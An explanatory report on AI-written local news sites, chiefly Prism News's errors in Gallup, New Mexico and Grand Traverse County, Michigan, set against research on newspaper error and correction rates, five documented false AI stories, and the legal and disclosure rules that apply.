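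According to The Markup's *Could this mysterious California news site influence the 2026 election?*, the California Courier had spent more than $80,000 since 2021 on Facebook advertisements for its stories, many of which attacked Democrats. The site gives no information about its owner. One of its few named writers describes himself as a content creator for the Lincoln Media Foundation, which has ties to a conservative donors' club in Orange County, and the Courier promoted one of the foundation's documentaries an hour after the foundation did. This suggests a connection between the Courier and the foundation but doesn't prove one. Neither the Courier nor the Lincoln organisations answered The Markup's questions. The Courier has the same name as a 67-year-old paper for Armenian Americans, whose publisher had never heard of the site.

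### What language models changed

Most of this did not require a language model. Metric Media was filling its sites with press releases and automated stories before ChatGPT existed, and Local Report relied on aggregation and a few human writers. The Markup could not say whether the California Courier uses AI.

Metric Media's older method used templates, in which software fills gaps in a fixed text with data from a table. One set of templated stories covered grants to election offices from a nonprofit that Mark Zuckerberg had funded, and seems designed to suggest that the money helped Democrats. The network ran more than 650 stories on the subject. In Jasper County, South Carolina, Republican turnout had risen more than Democratic turnout, but the software still produced a headline in which Democratic support "rises -3%" after Zuckerberg's donations. The opening sentence gave the Republican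 increase as "only 36.5%". The Tow Center found 47 headlines with the same kind of problem.

A current language model probably wouldn't write "rises -3%". If someone asked it to make the same case about Jasper County, it might reply that the numbers show the opposite, or it might write a smoother argument that is just as misleading and much harder for readers to spot.

Templates also work only where the same data exist for every county. A language model can rewrite any article on any subject, so the Standard could offer stories about hospital deaths and budget talks without a dataset or a human writer. Image generators supply the staff photos. The largest change is probably in the labor required. Local Report needed six people who could write political news, while Chapin needed 15 minutes.

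Language models have done much less to help these sites find an audience. Chapin's pages had about 13 visitors each, the Courier had to pay Facebook, and Metric Media paid for postage. That could change if chatbots start to repeat what such sites publish. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) found ChatGPT picking up sites of unknown origin in key House races.

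### Who gets caught

These investigations show how particular sites worked but are a poor guide to how common each type is, because they mainly cover operators who were careless or had to file public accounts. Chapin left links to his own company in the code of his sites. The Tow Center could follow Metric Media's money because American election and tax law requires PACs and nonprofits to report what they spend. A property developer who paid a site's owner directly for a favourable article about a rezoning vote would leave no such filing. OPB couldn't identify the people behind the Daily Tidings, even though they made many mistakes, including naming a false owner who was easy to telephone.

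Working journalists were also the first to notice most of these sites. OPB's reporters recognised their own stories. Downey now works at WHYY, the public broadcaster that owns Billy Penn. The host of Question Everything heard about the South Florida Standard from a friend who is a reporter. If an operator used invented names to publish rewritten press releases for a county with no newsroom, no journalist would have a similar reason to look.

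## One AI publisher in two counties: Gallup and Grand Traverse

Prism News was fairly open about using software to write its articles. In May 2026 its owner, a Tel Aviv start-up, announced a network of more than 200 AI-written publications. Some covered hobbies such as bonsai and sourdough baking, some were for employees of particular companies, and others covered local news, in 84 counties by Prism's count. Reporters looked closely at two of the local sites. Grand Traverse County, in northern Michigan, has several working newsrooms. McKinley County, New Mexico, has fewer, and its largest town, Gallup, lost its daily paper in early 2026. Prism ran both sites, apparently with the same software, so comparing them gives some idea of how much an AI publisher depends on other local journalism.

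### How Prism worked

Prism had four employees, according to the LinkedIn pages cited in Interlochen Public Radio's *Michigan’s newest newsrooms are AI machines built on others’ reporting* (2026). It planned to create hundreds of sites, automate them and earn money from advertising. The Grand Traverse site published two to six local stories a day. If all 84 county sites matched that pace, Prism was publishing roughly 170 to 500 local stories a day, and each employee would have had to read at least 40 a day to check them all.

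Prism stated on its disclosure page that "individual articles are not hand-edited before publication", although people supervised each publication as a whole. Software checked each article's quality before it appeared. Prism warned on the same page that the system could still misspell names, miss context and put dates in the wrong order.

The articles appeared under the names of about 40 invented reporters. One of them, "Dr." Elena Rodriguez, was credited with an article about a measles outbreak among farmworkers in Arizona. Each name had a small "AI" badge that linked to an explanation, but Prism's social media accounts apparently had no such notice, according to Spin Class' *The Tiny Israeli Start-Up Behind Hundreds of AI Pink Slime News Sites* (2026). Anyone who saw only a Facebook post would have had little reason to suspect that the reporter did not exist.

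Alex Mahadevan, who directs the digital media literacy project at the Poynter Institute, a journalism school and research centre, classes Prism as pink slime. It was a mild case, because the company disclosed more than most such operators do and Interlochen Public Radio found no sign of a political purpose.

### The company's defence

In its launch announcement, Prism Media (2026) cited Medill's 2025 count of news deserts. It argued that a rural county of 30,000 people has an audience for local news but can't attract enough advertising to support a traditional newspaper, and that AI makes publishing cheap enough to serve it. In another version, Prism described the shortage of local news more bluntly and said the company "was built to fix that".

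The argument about costs is sound, as the worked example of an automated edition showed. But Prism also promised residents news of government decisions and school boards, and it had no reporters to send to the meetings. Many of its counties weren't short of news either. Both announcements used the example of Onondaga County, New York, which includes the city of Syracuse. However, Zachary Metzger, who directs Medill's count, noticed that several of the 84 counties had lost a newspaper fairly recently, so the network reached some of the places it claimed to serve.

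Daniel Koren, Prism's head of growth partnerships, gave the company's most detailed reply to critics in emails to Spin Class, a newsletter about media and influence. He denied that Prism copied articles. He wrote that its system used licensed AI search tools to gather facts from "multiple independent sources" and then wrote an article from scratch, often with a different angle.

That may have been the design, but some articles clearly relied on one source. Allan Leibowitz, who runs a website about electronic drums, found that Prism had published matching articles for eight of his ten stories between June 10 and July 15, 2026, including his interviews and product tests. He discovered this after Koren emailed him one of the rewrites and suggested that he share it with his readers. That rewrite ranked drum equipment using figures from an outdated version of his results.

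Koren also wrote that Prism corrected mistakes when it became aware of them, and that each solution could "immediately become a permanent improvement to the system". This is an advantage of automation, because a new rule in Prism's software could have improved 84 county sites overnight, while an editor who learns to watch for a certain mistake improves only one newspaper. But somebody has to tell the company about the mistake first, and Koren would not explain how Prism found out about mistakes.

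### Gallup, October 2025 to August 2026

Prism McKinley County opened in October 2025, seven months before the company announced its network. Gallup, a town of about 20,000 people on the border of the Navajo Nation, still had a daily newspaper then. The Gallup Independent printed its last issue on January 31, 2026, as Lohmann reported in *NM news desert grows with closure of longtime Gallup newspaper* (2026). Its publisher, Bob Zollinger, had struggled with falling advertising revenue for years and had tried to sell the paper, according to the Albuquerque Journal's *Gallup Independent shutting down after almost a century of reporting*. (The Independent's own front page gave its age as 62 years. Human reporters can disagree about dates too.)

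In May 2026 Prism covered a data centre proposed for the Gallup Tradeport, an industrial site. The Gallup Sun, a weekly that still publishes in the town, had broken the story and reported that the city council put off its decision on April 28. Straight Arrow's *When AI reports the news, facts don’t always get in the way* notes that Prism's article gave the date as April 29.

The errors in July were more serious. On July 18 Prism reported that two women had been robbed and beaten at the Gallup Walmart, one of the town's main grocery stores, but further down, the article dated the robbery to March 3, 2020. People shared the article about 250 times and left dozens of comments, most of them complaining about security at the store. Police Chief Erin Toadlena-Pablo did not know where Prism got its information, according to *As Gallup officials respond to recent flooding* (Lohmann, 2026), an article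 for the nonprofit news site Source NM.

By late July, heavy monsoon rain had flooded streets and damaged homes in Gallup, and a large water main had broken. Prism published a story about a woman who had drowned in a flood the year before. Matt Robinson, the city's tourism and marketing manager, said the story led people to believe that the new floods had killed her. City officials said the floods had caused no deaths or injuries, which Prism could have confirmed with one phone call to the police.

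The site had about 7,400 followers on Facebook, the most of any Prism site in New Mexico. That number equals more than a third of Gallup's population, though some followers must have lived elsewhere. Officials had to use part of a meeting about the floods and the broken main to decide how to warn residents about Prism. The police department then posted on Facebook, advising people to use "verified sources and/or official government channels". Officials said the stories caused fear and confusion and took up their time during an emergency. Nobody reported that a resident was physically harmed because of the stories.

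Source NM published its account on July 27. Soon afterwards, Prism ran its own article, headlined "Gallup officials warn AI news is spreading flood misinformation". It cited Source NM and mentioned a similar warning from the Gallup Sun, but never identified Prism as the outlet the officials meant. A human editor would almost certainly have noticed the connection, or else hidden it on purpose. Prism's software probably found a local story about floods and rewrote it like any other.

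On August 13 the whole network went offline "for maintenance", according to Spin Class' *I Try to Assume Stupidity Instead of Malice* (2026). By August 17 every site carried the same notice, which described Prism as an "initial experiment" that was now complete and announced that all activity was suspended for the foreseeable future. The company gave no reason.

### How an old drowning becomes news

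Mahadevan had been tracking Prism across the country, and McKinley County stood out to him. Elsewhere, Prism's articles were unattributed, recycled and sometimes false, but they at least drew on newsrooms or other credible sources. In McKinley County they seemed to draw largely on Facebook posts. This is an expert's impression, nobody has published the posts behind the two July stories, and the data centre article also drew on federal data. Still, his explanation fits the errors, because social media posts are often very hard to date.

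Suppose a resident worried about the rain shares last year's article about a drowning, and the post carries today's date. Another resident writes, "Thinking of the family who lost their daughter at the crossing," which could refer to a death yesterday or the anniversary of one. Neighbours know which because they remember the death. Software that reads only the post doesn't have that information.

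Even a professional news report can be hard to date. In the autumn of 2025, floodwater swept a woman away about five miles south of Gallup. The Navajo Times' *Search continues for Sharon Cachini swept away in floodwaters near Gallup* says this happened on "Sunday night" but never gives the month or year. The newspaper's website shows the current date at the top of its pages, so on July 16, 2026, "Thursday, July 16, 2026" appeared above this story from the previous year. A program that mistook this for the publication date would date her disappearance to July 12, 2026. The only other full date on the page is one from 2023 in the reporter's biography.

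The newspaper's follow-up, *Body of missing woman found after days of searching* (2025), appeared under the same misleading banner. Two photo captions dated September 29, 2025, are all that fix the year, and a program that collects only the text of an article might discard them. There is no evidence that Prism used either page, or that this was the death it reported. (The follow-up also shows what a reporter can add. The woman's brother told the Navajo Times that officials had been promising a bridge in the area for decades.)

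The number of other articles also matters. In a city with several newsrooms, a search for news about a flood would return many recent reports, and software could detect that none of them mentioned a death. In a place with little coverage, a report of last year's drowning may be among the best matches. Metzger told Straight Arrow that AI publishers with few sources are "going to end up pulling things from a year ago", because the software can't detect that they are old.

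This could explain the drowning story but not the robbery story, because Prism's own article included the date of the robbery and the software still published it as news. A rule against reporting crimes more than a month old without an explanation would have stopped it. That rule would not have caught the drowning story if its date was missing or wrong. Someone would have needed to find a second source.

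Old stories appeared with new dates on Prism's website and Facebook page. Mahadevan told Interlochen Public Radio that people on social media see little more than a picture and a headline. Many people who shared the robbery story may not have read as far as the line about 2020.

### Grand Traverse County

In Michigan, Prism had plenty of fresh reporting to rewrite. One of its articles was about Jonah Ezell, a young chicken farmer. It summarised a story from UpNorthLive, a local television station's news site, and used real photographs of his farm. Ezell read the article and described it as "really just a summary of a story". He told Interlochen Public Radio that nobody from Prism had ever contacted him.

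Most of the text seems to have been accurate enough, but the radio station found several errors. One article placed Traverse City, the county's main city, in southwest Michigan, when it is in the northwest. Another misstated how much the state spends on sending children elsewhere for mental health care. A third gave the wrong reason for a petition to recall the county's prosecuting attorney. This last error is the most troubling, because residents deciding whether to sign need to know what the official is accused of.

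The pictures were often worse than the text. Prism added AI illustrations to its articles, sometimes beside real photographs taken from other outlets. In some illustrations, the software had changed a person's race. The one of Ezell showed him on a hill at sunset above chicken houses that he doesn't own, and he worried that readers would think he farmed on a much larger scale than he does. After Traverse City flooded in April 2026, Prism's only image showed sheriff's deputies rescuing a group of people in a life raft, which never happened. Prism labeled these pictures as AI illustrations, but readers couldn't tell from the label which parts of a scene were false.

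Prism also published the name of a teenager in its version of an Interlochen Public Radio story, though the station had deliberately kept the teenager anonymous. The station had interviewed a parent of the teenager, who was attacked at a residential facility with a long history of abuse allegations. Maxwell Howard, the station's reporter, guessed that the software had matched the details with public sources such as local government records. Prism would not explain how it happened.

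If Howard is right, the software made this mistake because it had too much material. Koren presented the use of several sources as a strength, and it would be one for checking a date. But an editor who withholds a name relies on other people not to look it up. Software that fills gaps in one source with facts from another can undo the editor's decision without anyone at the company noticing.

After Interlochen Public Radio wrote to Prism, the company corrected several stories. It also removed the teenager's name without adding a note about the removal.

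### The two counties side by side

| | McKinley County | Grand Traverse County |
|---|---|---|
| What the software could draw on | A weekly paper, a few other outlets, federal data and, apparently, many Facebook posts | New articles and photographs from several newsrooms |
| Errors that people reported | Old events presented as new, and a council decision misdated by a day | Wrong details in rewritten stories, false illustrations, a withheld name |
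| Who noticed | City officials, the police and the Gallup Sun | Reporters at Interlochen Public Radio |
| What happened next | Public warnings, but no reported correction | Prism corrected several stories and removed the name |

When Prism rewrote a story from a Michigan newsroom, a reporter had already established that the event was real and recent, and an editor had judged it worth publishing that day. Nobody had done that work for a Facebook post. Prism could get the details of a newsroom's story wrong, but it was unlikely to report the event a year late.

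The data centre story suggests that this depends more on the source than on the county, though it is only one article. A Gallup newspaper had already covered the council's decision, and the story was off by one day, an error similar to those Prism made in Michigan.

The people who found the errors also had different reasons to look. Howard and his colleagues were checking rewrites of stories that they or their competitors had reported, so they could spot a wrong figure or motive. Gallup's officials were running the flood response, so they knew that nobody had drowned and were well placed to correct a story that frightened residents. They would have had much less reason to complain if Prism had wrongly reported that the city's ageing drains had passed an inspection, and the town no longer has a daily paper to challenge such a story.

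The reason the corrections differed is unclear. Neither Lohmann nor Straight Arrow says that the Gallup articles were corrected, or that anyone in Gallup wrote to Prism to request corrections. Prism did not answer either outlet's questions. Its software turned the officials' warning into an article, but that doesn't mean any of the four employees read the warning. Prism may simply have answered the complaints that arrived by email from a radio station preparing a critical report.

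### Other explanations for the difference

The two counties differ in much more than their supply of news, so this isn't a controlled comparison. They also came to attention because something had gone wrong. Nobody checked a random sample of Prism's articles from either county, as Russell and colleagues did with newspapers, so there are no error rates to compare. At two to six stories a day, the Grand Traverse site would have published 200 to 600 articles in 100 days, and Interlochen Public Radio described a handful of errors. The McKinley site may also have run hundreds of accurate items alongside the bad ones.

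The kinds of error reported in each county may also depend on who was checking. Prism could have published false illustrations in Gallup and stories about old crimes in Traverse City without anyone writing about them.

Gallup also still has some journalism. Mahadevan said it seemed to be an actual news desert, but Metzger disagreed. Besides the weekly Sun, residents have a monthly magazine, the Gallup Journey, and Metzger pointed to two public broadcasting stations in the area, in Zuni Pueblo and Pine Hill. Gallup has another public radio station, KGLP-FM, whose board chair is a former managing editor of the Independent, according to the New Mexico News Port's *Gallup feels the loss of its daily paper*. Some of these outlets are fragile. The Zuni station got 95% of its revenue from federal funding, which Congress has since cut. Still, the comparison is between a county with thin coverage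 and one with good coverage, and Prism might have done worse in a county with none.

The order of events makes it harder still to blame the closure of the Independent. Prism had already been publishing in McKinley County for more than three months when the paper closed, and it isn't clear how much of the Independent's reporting was online for the software to use. If the closure made Prism's articles worse, recycled stories should have become more common after January. Checking the dates of events in articles from before and after the paper's last issue would test this, but it would now require saved copies, because Prism has emptied its website and cleared months of posts from its local Facebook pages, as Howard reported in *Prism News shuts down network of more than 200 AI-generated local news* (2026).

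## Who finds the errors, and what happens next

Newspapers with full newsrooms also make many mistakes and correct very few of them. Scott Maier, a journalism researcher at the University of Oregon, measured both the errors and the corrections in his surveys of American dailies. His figures are a fairer standard for AI-written news than perfect accuracy.

### Errors in ordinary newspapers

For a study published in 2005, Maier's team collected locally written stories from 14 dailies, ranging from the Philadelphia Inquirer to the Aberdeen American News. For each story, they asked one person named in it who had first-hand knowledge of the events to list any errors. Of the 4,800 people they contacted, 3,287 replied. *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012) reports that they found at least one factual error in 48% of the stories. At the most accurate paper,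 the share was 42%.

The most common complaint was misquotation, in 21% of stories, followed by inaccurate headlines and wrong numbers. Only about 2% of stories had a wrong date. Most of the errors were small, with an average rating of 2.8 on a scale from 1 (minor) to 7 (major). When asked what caused the errors, people most often said the reporter hadn't understood the subject. They blamed bad information from the source, usually themselves, for less than 1% of the flawed stories.

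The survey's results depend on these people's word for what was wrong. Someone who regrets a remark may call it a misquotation, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to reply. Even if everyone who didn't reply had found no errors, though, the rate would still have been about 33%. In an Irish study from 2009, researchers checked 54 newspaper items themselves and found errors in 29, a slightly higher share than Maier found.

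These rates are very different from those in the audit of AI use in American newspapers, where Russell and colleagues found errors in five of 100 human-written articles and 41 of 100 AI-written ones. The difference probably reflects how the errors were found rather than a tenfold improvement in newspapers' accuracy over twenty years. Maier asked people who had been at the meeting or the accident, while the audit's checkers had to rely on what they could look up. An outsider can find out that a programme ends in 2027, but usually can't tell that a reporter misquoted the woman who runs it.

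The audit's 41% and Maier's 48% therefore don't show that AI is about as accurate as a reporter. Maier's questionnaire, if sent to people named in AI-written articles, would probably turn up more errors than the audit did.

Like aggregators, human journalists pass on mistakes in text they didn't report themselves. Porlezza and colleagues describe German research from 1999 on the small share of news agency reports that contained errors. The newspapers that used those reports spread the errors without correcting them.

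In a follow-up study, Maier looked for published corrections at ten newspapers. People named in their stories had found 2,615 errors in 1,220 of them, Slate reported. The newspapers ran corrections for 23 of those stories, or under 2%, and none corrected more than 4.2% of its flawed stories.

Part of the explanation is that hardly anyone complained. In Nieman Reports' *Let's Talk*, Maier wrote that only about one in ten people who spotted an error told the newspaper. Many thought the error was too small to matter, and others expected no result or feared retaliation. Those who expected no result had some reason to, since only four of the 130 stories whose sources did tell the paper got corrections (3.1%), compared with 19 of the other 1,090 (1.7%). With so few corrections, the difference could easily be chance.

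So an AI publisher that corrected one flawed article in 50 would match these papers.

### Five false stories

Journalists have documented false local stories that AI wrote or helped write. These five are among those with the most detail about how the error was found.

| Place and publisher | What was false | Apparent cause | Who noticed | How long it stood | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridgeton, New Jersey (NewsBreak), 2023 | A fatal shooting on Christmas Day | Disputed; NewsBreak blames another website | Local police | Four days | Removed |
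| Erie, Pennsylvania (NewsBreak), 2024 | A 24-hour foot clinic for homeless people | NewsBreak blames web pages belonging to charities | The charity in the story | Unclear | Removed |
| Cody, Wyoming (Cody Enterprise), 2024 | Quotes in at least seven stories | A new reporter used a chatbot, and his editor missed it | A reporter at a rival paper | Up to two months | Resignation, review and apology |
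| East Finchley, London (North London News), 2025 | A residents' association, its chair and several journalists | A model added details while rewriting | Local publishers and a trade magazine | Probably a month or more | No known correction |
| Enfield, London (London News North), 2026 | A school conversion that was really in Connecticut | Two places with the same name | A trade magazine | Unclear | Unclear |

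The aggregator app NewsBreak published the Bridgeton story on December 24, 2023, according to a Reuters investigation reprinted in The Standard. Kennedy, in *Reuters exposes NewsBreak’s Chinese ties and AI-based local news hallucinations*, quotes an NJ.com report that the story described a resident found dead on Christmas Day. By those dates, NewsBreak reported the killing a day before it supposedly happened. A program could have caught the error by comparing the two dates.

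The police posted on Facebook on December 27 that the story was "entirely false", and NewsBreak removed it the next day. NewsBreak told Reuters that the false information came from a website called findplace.xyz, whose operators did not respond to Reuters. The article circulated on social media despite a disclaimer at the end. According to Fox 29's *AI-generated story about deadly Christmas shooting is fake, South Jersey police warn*, the disclaimer said that the article included "content assisted by AI tools" and might contain errors.

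A few weeks earlier, a human reporter had made much the same mistake. Mid Hudson News, a small site in Newburgh, New York, reported a murder that never took place. The story cited one source, who had no first-hand knowledge of a killing. NewsBreak picked it up, and its software added a commentary that blamed social media for such violence. The Times Union, a newspaper in Albany, exposed the error. Because a person had written the original story, the newspaper could ask him to explain it, though his defence was weak. According to Kennedy, he said that he'd had a second source and that the city's spokesman had not replied in time, and asked, "How long do you wait?"

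The Erie charity, Harvest912, emailed NewsBreak on January 12, 2024, about two stories advertising a clinic that did not exist. The charity warned that homeless people would walk there in vain. NewsBreak eventually removed the stories and the ones about the Colorado food bank, which had to turn people away twice more after complaining.

CJ Baker of the nearby Powell Tribune found the errors in Cody because he regularly read the competition. Some quotes and closing lines in the Cody Enterprise seemed odd to him. A story about a shooting in Yellowstone National Park ended with a reflection on "the unpredictable nature of human behavior". Another, about a comedian who was to lead a parade, ended by explaining the inverted pyramid, the standard way of putting the most important facts first in a news story. *Reporter caught using artificial intelligence to create fake stories and quotes* (Hanson,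 2024) describes how Baker then checked a story about poaching. Two officials' quotes read as if they came from a press release, so he asked the agencies, and they had issued none.

In *After getting caught fabricating quotes, Cody reporter resigns*, Baker reports that seven people denied saying what the Cody Enterprise had quoted them as saying or denied speaking to its reporter, Aaron Pelczar. They ranged from the governor of Wyoming to the victim of an alleged crime. Pelczar conceded that his AI tool might have made the quotes up. The governor's office has press staff, but it learned of two false quotes only when Baker called. The Enterprise's editor later found that the invented quotes sounded like things the people would say, which may be why nobody had objected.

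North London News also left the words "Inverted Pyramid Structure" in several stories as subheadings. Its article about a housing plan in East Finchley included a paragraph of model output saying that it would now write a news report with good search ranking. In *London news website publishes misleading ‘AI-generated fiction’*, Tobitt reports finding no trace of the residents' association that the article quoted or of its chair, "Sarah Johnson". Another article credited its account of a planning meeting to "Jane Doe of Barnet Times". It also named a planning committee chair who had stopped being a councillor years before, and misspelt his name.

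Most of these errors would be easy to miss. The stories were based on real reporting by papers such as the Barnet Post, so the main points were often right. David Floyd, whose company publishes the Barnet Post, told Tobitt that a member of the public could easily fail to realise how much of the rest was rubbish.

The Enfield error appeared on London News North, a different site with a similar name, which reported that a school in Enfield would become flats for older people. The story seems to have come from Greenwich Time, a Connecticut newspaper, and to have been about Enfield, Connecticut. *A group of AI-generated local news websites* (Tameez, 2026) summarises a Press Gazette investigation of several sites that confuse British and American places in this way. Prism's software seems to have made a different kind of error in Gallup, where it got the timing of an event wrong.

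### Why an unwatched county looks cleaner

In all five cases, whoever revealed the error was either directly affected by it or had a professional reason to read closely. Some places have far more of these people than others, so the number of known errors is a poor measure of the total.

Suppose an AI publisher makes 100 errors a year in each of two counties. One county has two newspapers whose reporters read the site, while the other has no newsroom.

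| Illustrative figures | County with newsrooms | County without |
|---|---|---|
| Errors published | 100 | 100 |
| Chance that somebody publicly reports an error | 30% | 2% |
| Known errors | 30 | 2 |

A count of public complaints would make the site look 15 times worse in the county with newsrooms. In the other county, it could publish 1,000 errors and still look better, because people would know about only 20 of them.

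These percentages are invented, but counts of real errors have risen sharply when people looked harder. The New York Times published about one correction a day in 1982 and nine a day in 2004. Slate argues that the increase came from the paper inviting corrections by email and through a free phone line, not from a drop in accuracy. After National Public Radio adopted a stricter corrections policy, its corrections page listed nearly as many errors in one month as in the previous two years. A decline in the quality of its journalism is very unlikely to explain such a large and sudden increase.

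Something similar happens when newsrooms recheck AI-written text. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list of mishaps, includes the technology site CNET, which had published 77 articles written with an AI tool. After somebody pointed out errors in one, editors checked the rest and issued corrections on 41. Business Insider began with two essays by a contributor with a false identity and eventually removed 38 essays. At the Mississippi Free Press, a nonprofit newsroom, an editor saw nothing wrong with an AI-written column until its supposed author sent an invoice under another name.

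The errors people report are also not typical. Police will deny a false report of a murder, but hardly anyone will write in about a misdescribed zoning rule. Kennedy makes this point about NewsBreak, whose less dramatic errors are harder for readers to recognise.

Researchers can avoid these problems by choosing articles at random and checking every one, whether or not anybody has complained. The data journalist Jonathan Stray suggested that newsrooms do this themselves. A paper that publishes 1,000 stories a month would check two a day, or 60 a month, and Stray estimates that this would measure the share of stories with errors to within about ten percentage points. That is slightly optimistic. The usual formula for the margin, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share with errors and n is the number checked, gives about 12 or 13 points if half the stories have errors. Three months of checking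 would reduce the margin to about seven.

To study AI publishers, researchers would have to save articles as they appeared, since the sites can change or vanish. They could mix in articles from ordinary newspapers and hide the publisher's name, so that the checkers did not look harder at the AI text. For each article, they would compare the claims with public records and call the people it named, as Maier did. They would also need a rule for people they couldn't find. Maier could treat a missing reply as simply a missing reply, but Sarah Johnson's failure to reply probably means the article contains an error.

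Researchers would need roughly 700 articles from each county to tell an error rate of 10% from one of 15%. At $10 for a 20-minute call, as in the earlier example, one call per article would cost $14,000 for both counties. The same sample would show how many errors usually go unnoticed. If 70 of the 700 articles had errors and residents or officials had publicly objected to only one or two of them, the chance of detection would be about 2%.

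### Who has to answer

When the Cody Enterprise learned that it had printed false quotes, its editor, Chris Bacon, took responsibility. He wrote that he had failed to catch them and that "it was my job". He reviewed everything Pelczar had written in two months there and called people to ask whether they had said what the paper had printed.

Tobitt wrote to the two general email addresses on North London News's website. One message bounced and nobody answered the other. (Cracknell writes in *How AI is polluting the internet* that both bounced, but Tobitt's account is first-hand.) The site named its owner as Times Intelligence Media Group, which had no other presence online.

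In September 2025, Press Gazette contacted Plymleaks, a site in Plymouth, after readers raised concerns that its stories were AI-written. It got no reply. Then the site's main author, "George Granton", published an article complaining that the city council was wasting taxpayers' money by investigating the site. The council had told Granton, in reply to a freedom of information request, that it believed the site's two writers, including Granton, were AI creations. Granton answered that a pseudonym would not change whether the facts were accurate. That is true, but a resident who finds an error still needs to reach someone who can check it.

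British readers can take complaints about accuracy to a press regulator such as the Independent Press Standards Organisation, but only if the publisher has chosen to join. American newspapers have no equivalent regulator, and American law generally does not require publishers to correct mistakes. But many states limit libel damages if the publisher has promptly printed a retraction, which gives a publisher that expects a lawsuit some reason to correct itself.

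Defamation law lets people sue over false statements that damage their reputations. In the United States, a private person generally has to show that the publisher was at least careless. A public official has to show that the publisher knew the statement was false or had serious doubts about it. Because software has no state of mind, a court would have to consider what the people who run it knew. A company could argue that nobody knew the article was false because nobody had read it before publication. The official could reply that it is reckless to publish unread text from software known to invent things. The official's argument seems stronger, at least where the company had already received complaints, but courts have had few chances to rule on it.

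Most of the false stories in the table would never get that far. The Bridgeton article referred only to a "local resident", and an American city cannot sue for libel on its own behalf. The chair of the East Finchley residents' association doesn't seem to exist, so there is no one to bring a claim. Wrong opening times can leave people without food, but they don't damage a food bank's reputation in the way libel law usually requires. A false accusation against a named person would be a stronger case, though a claimant in London would still have to find the owner of North London News.

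### Platforms and AI-written text

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 can also block many claims. It protects websites and apps from most lawsuits over material that somebody else provided. If Prism posted a false story on Facebook, the person it harmed could sue Prism but generally not Facebook. The law does not protect a company that is even partly responsible for creating or developing the material.

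In the Bridgeton case, Section 230 would probably have protected NewsBreak if findplace.xyz wrote the article and NewsBreak only displayed it. If NewsBreak's own software wrote it, using something from findplace.xyz, the company would have helped to create the text and would probably have had no protection. The Newburgh story involved both situations, since the false report came from Mid Hudson News and NewsBreak's software wrote the commentary.

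Summaries and light rewrites are harder to classify. An aggregator could argue that a summary that accurately repeats another site's false claim adds nothing to it, so the claim still belongs to the other site. But the aggregator's software wrote every sentence of the summary. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, the legislators who wrote Section 230, have said that it should not cover generative AI, but their view does not bind the courts.

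Warnings to readers may help companies, too. In 2025 a Georgia court rejected a libel claim against OpenAI by Mark Walters, a radio host, over a false accusation ChatGPT had produced about him. The court's reasons included OpenAI's warnings about errors and the fact that the journalist who received the answer hadn't believed it. An AI publisher couldn't count on the same result, because it presents its articles as news and thousands of people may believe them. But the case gives companies a legal reason to add notices like NewsBreak's, even if readers ignore them.

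Disclosure laws are meant to make such notices compulsory. Two had start dates in August 2026, but neither would have done much about the stories in the table. California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio but not text. The European Union's AI Act covers text published to inform the public, but exempts text that a person has reviewed and for which somebody takes editorial responsibility. It would also be hard to apply to a site written only for readers in Enfield, whether in Britain or the United States, because neither country is in the European Union.

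New York legislators proposed the FAIR News Act in 2026. The bill would require news organisations to label work that AI had substantially written and to have a person review it before publication. Publishers might challenge it as a restriction on free speech. The review would probably do more good than the label. NewsBreak's Bridgeton story already had a label, but an editor might have noticed that it reported a Christmas Day killing on Christmas Eve.

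### Can residents and officials do the correcting?

Some people expect errors to be corrected online without much help from editors or the law. Maier quotes the journalist Mathew Ingram, who wrote that it is fine to publish something short and then "update, edit and correct". In this view, readers notice mistakes quickly, and a police department or a resident can post a correction within minutes. Maier replied in Nieman Reports that researchers still needed to test whether this happens.

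The Bridgeton case gives the idea some support. The police did not need a newspaper to publish their denial, and NewsBreak removed the false story a day later. For a false alarm about a crime or a flood, an official Facebook page may well be the fastest way to publish a correction. But the story had been online for three days before the police posted.

The other cases are less encouraging. Wyoming's governor did not correct the quotes invented for him because his staff did not know about them. In Newburgh, the city's spokesman had a chance to stop the false murder story before it ran but did not reply in time. Harvest912 and the food bank spotted the errors about them because they ran the services described, but they could only email the company, and the food bank got no answer.

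Ordinary residents usually know less than any of these people. In Maier's surveys, nine out of ten people who found errors in stories about events they had witnessed didn't tell the paper, so it seems optimistic to rely on readers who weren't there. Most commenters on Prism's old robbery story in Gallup complained about the store's security, not the date.

Officials also have little reason to correct errors that flatter them. Social media posts can be wrong too, so a resident who sees a news site and an anonymous neighbour disagree doesn't know which to believe.

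Nieman Lab's *The corrections dilemma* (2023) describes a study in which readers who saw a correction understood the facts more accurately but trusted the outlet less. That gives publishers a reason to delete a false story quietly instead of correcting it. By the time Kennedy wrote about the Bridgeton shooting, the link to NewsBreak's article led to an error page, where anyone who had read the story would not have learned that nobody was shot.

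## Trials of AI coverage built from public records and community posts

Many of the false stories described so far came from poor sources, such as an undated Facebook post or another site's article. Local governments publish better material. Open-meeting laws require American councils and school boards to meet in public, and many local governments post videos, agendas, budgets and police logs online. An AI publisher that worked only from these records could tell residents about decisions no reporter had covered, without copying anybody's journalism.

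### Why a summary might be better than nothing

Few residents have time to watch local government meetings or read the records. Martin and Venugopal (2026), in *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech*, collected recordings of more than 25,000 council meetings in 115 Californian cities over ten years. The recordings total more than 75,000 hours, or about three hours a meeting and 65 hours a year for each city. If the school board and planning commission met for as long, a resident following all three would need about five working weeks a year. Meeting documents often fill dozens or hundreds of pages, according to *NLP for Local Governance Meeting Records* (2026), a survey of software for analysing them.

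Reporters can't keep up either. In Maine the number of journalists has fallen from 2,600 to just over 700 in 25 years, CJR reports. Jonathan Bash, whose company Locunity sells AI reports of public meetings, told the media journalist Langer that the East Bay Times in California has one civic reporter for a county with 450 elected officials.

So in many places the realistic alternative to an imperfect summary is no coverage. A resident who learns that the council will vote on Tuesday can attend, and the study of public notices described earlier suggests that people take part less when such information is harder to find.

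A small trial supports the same conclusion. *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (Yan, Krupnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that finds what residents said at council meetings, summarises it, and links each statement to the video. When someone searches for comments on housing, a language model writes an imaginary comment about housing, and the software looks for real ones that resemble it. This method raised the share of relevant results from 49% to 84%. Among 72 residents of Ann Arbor and Seattle, the share who correctly answered a question about council procedure rose from 53% to 74% after they used the tool. Some of that gain may come from answering the question twice, and knowing the procedure does not mean residents will attend a meeting.

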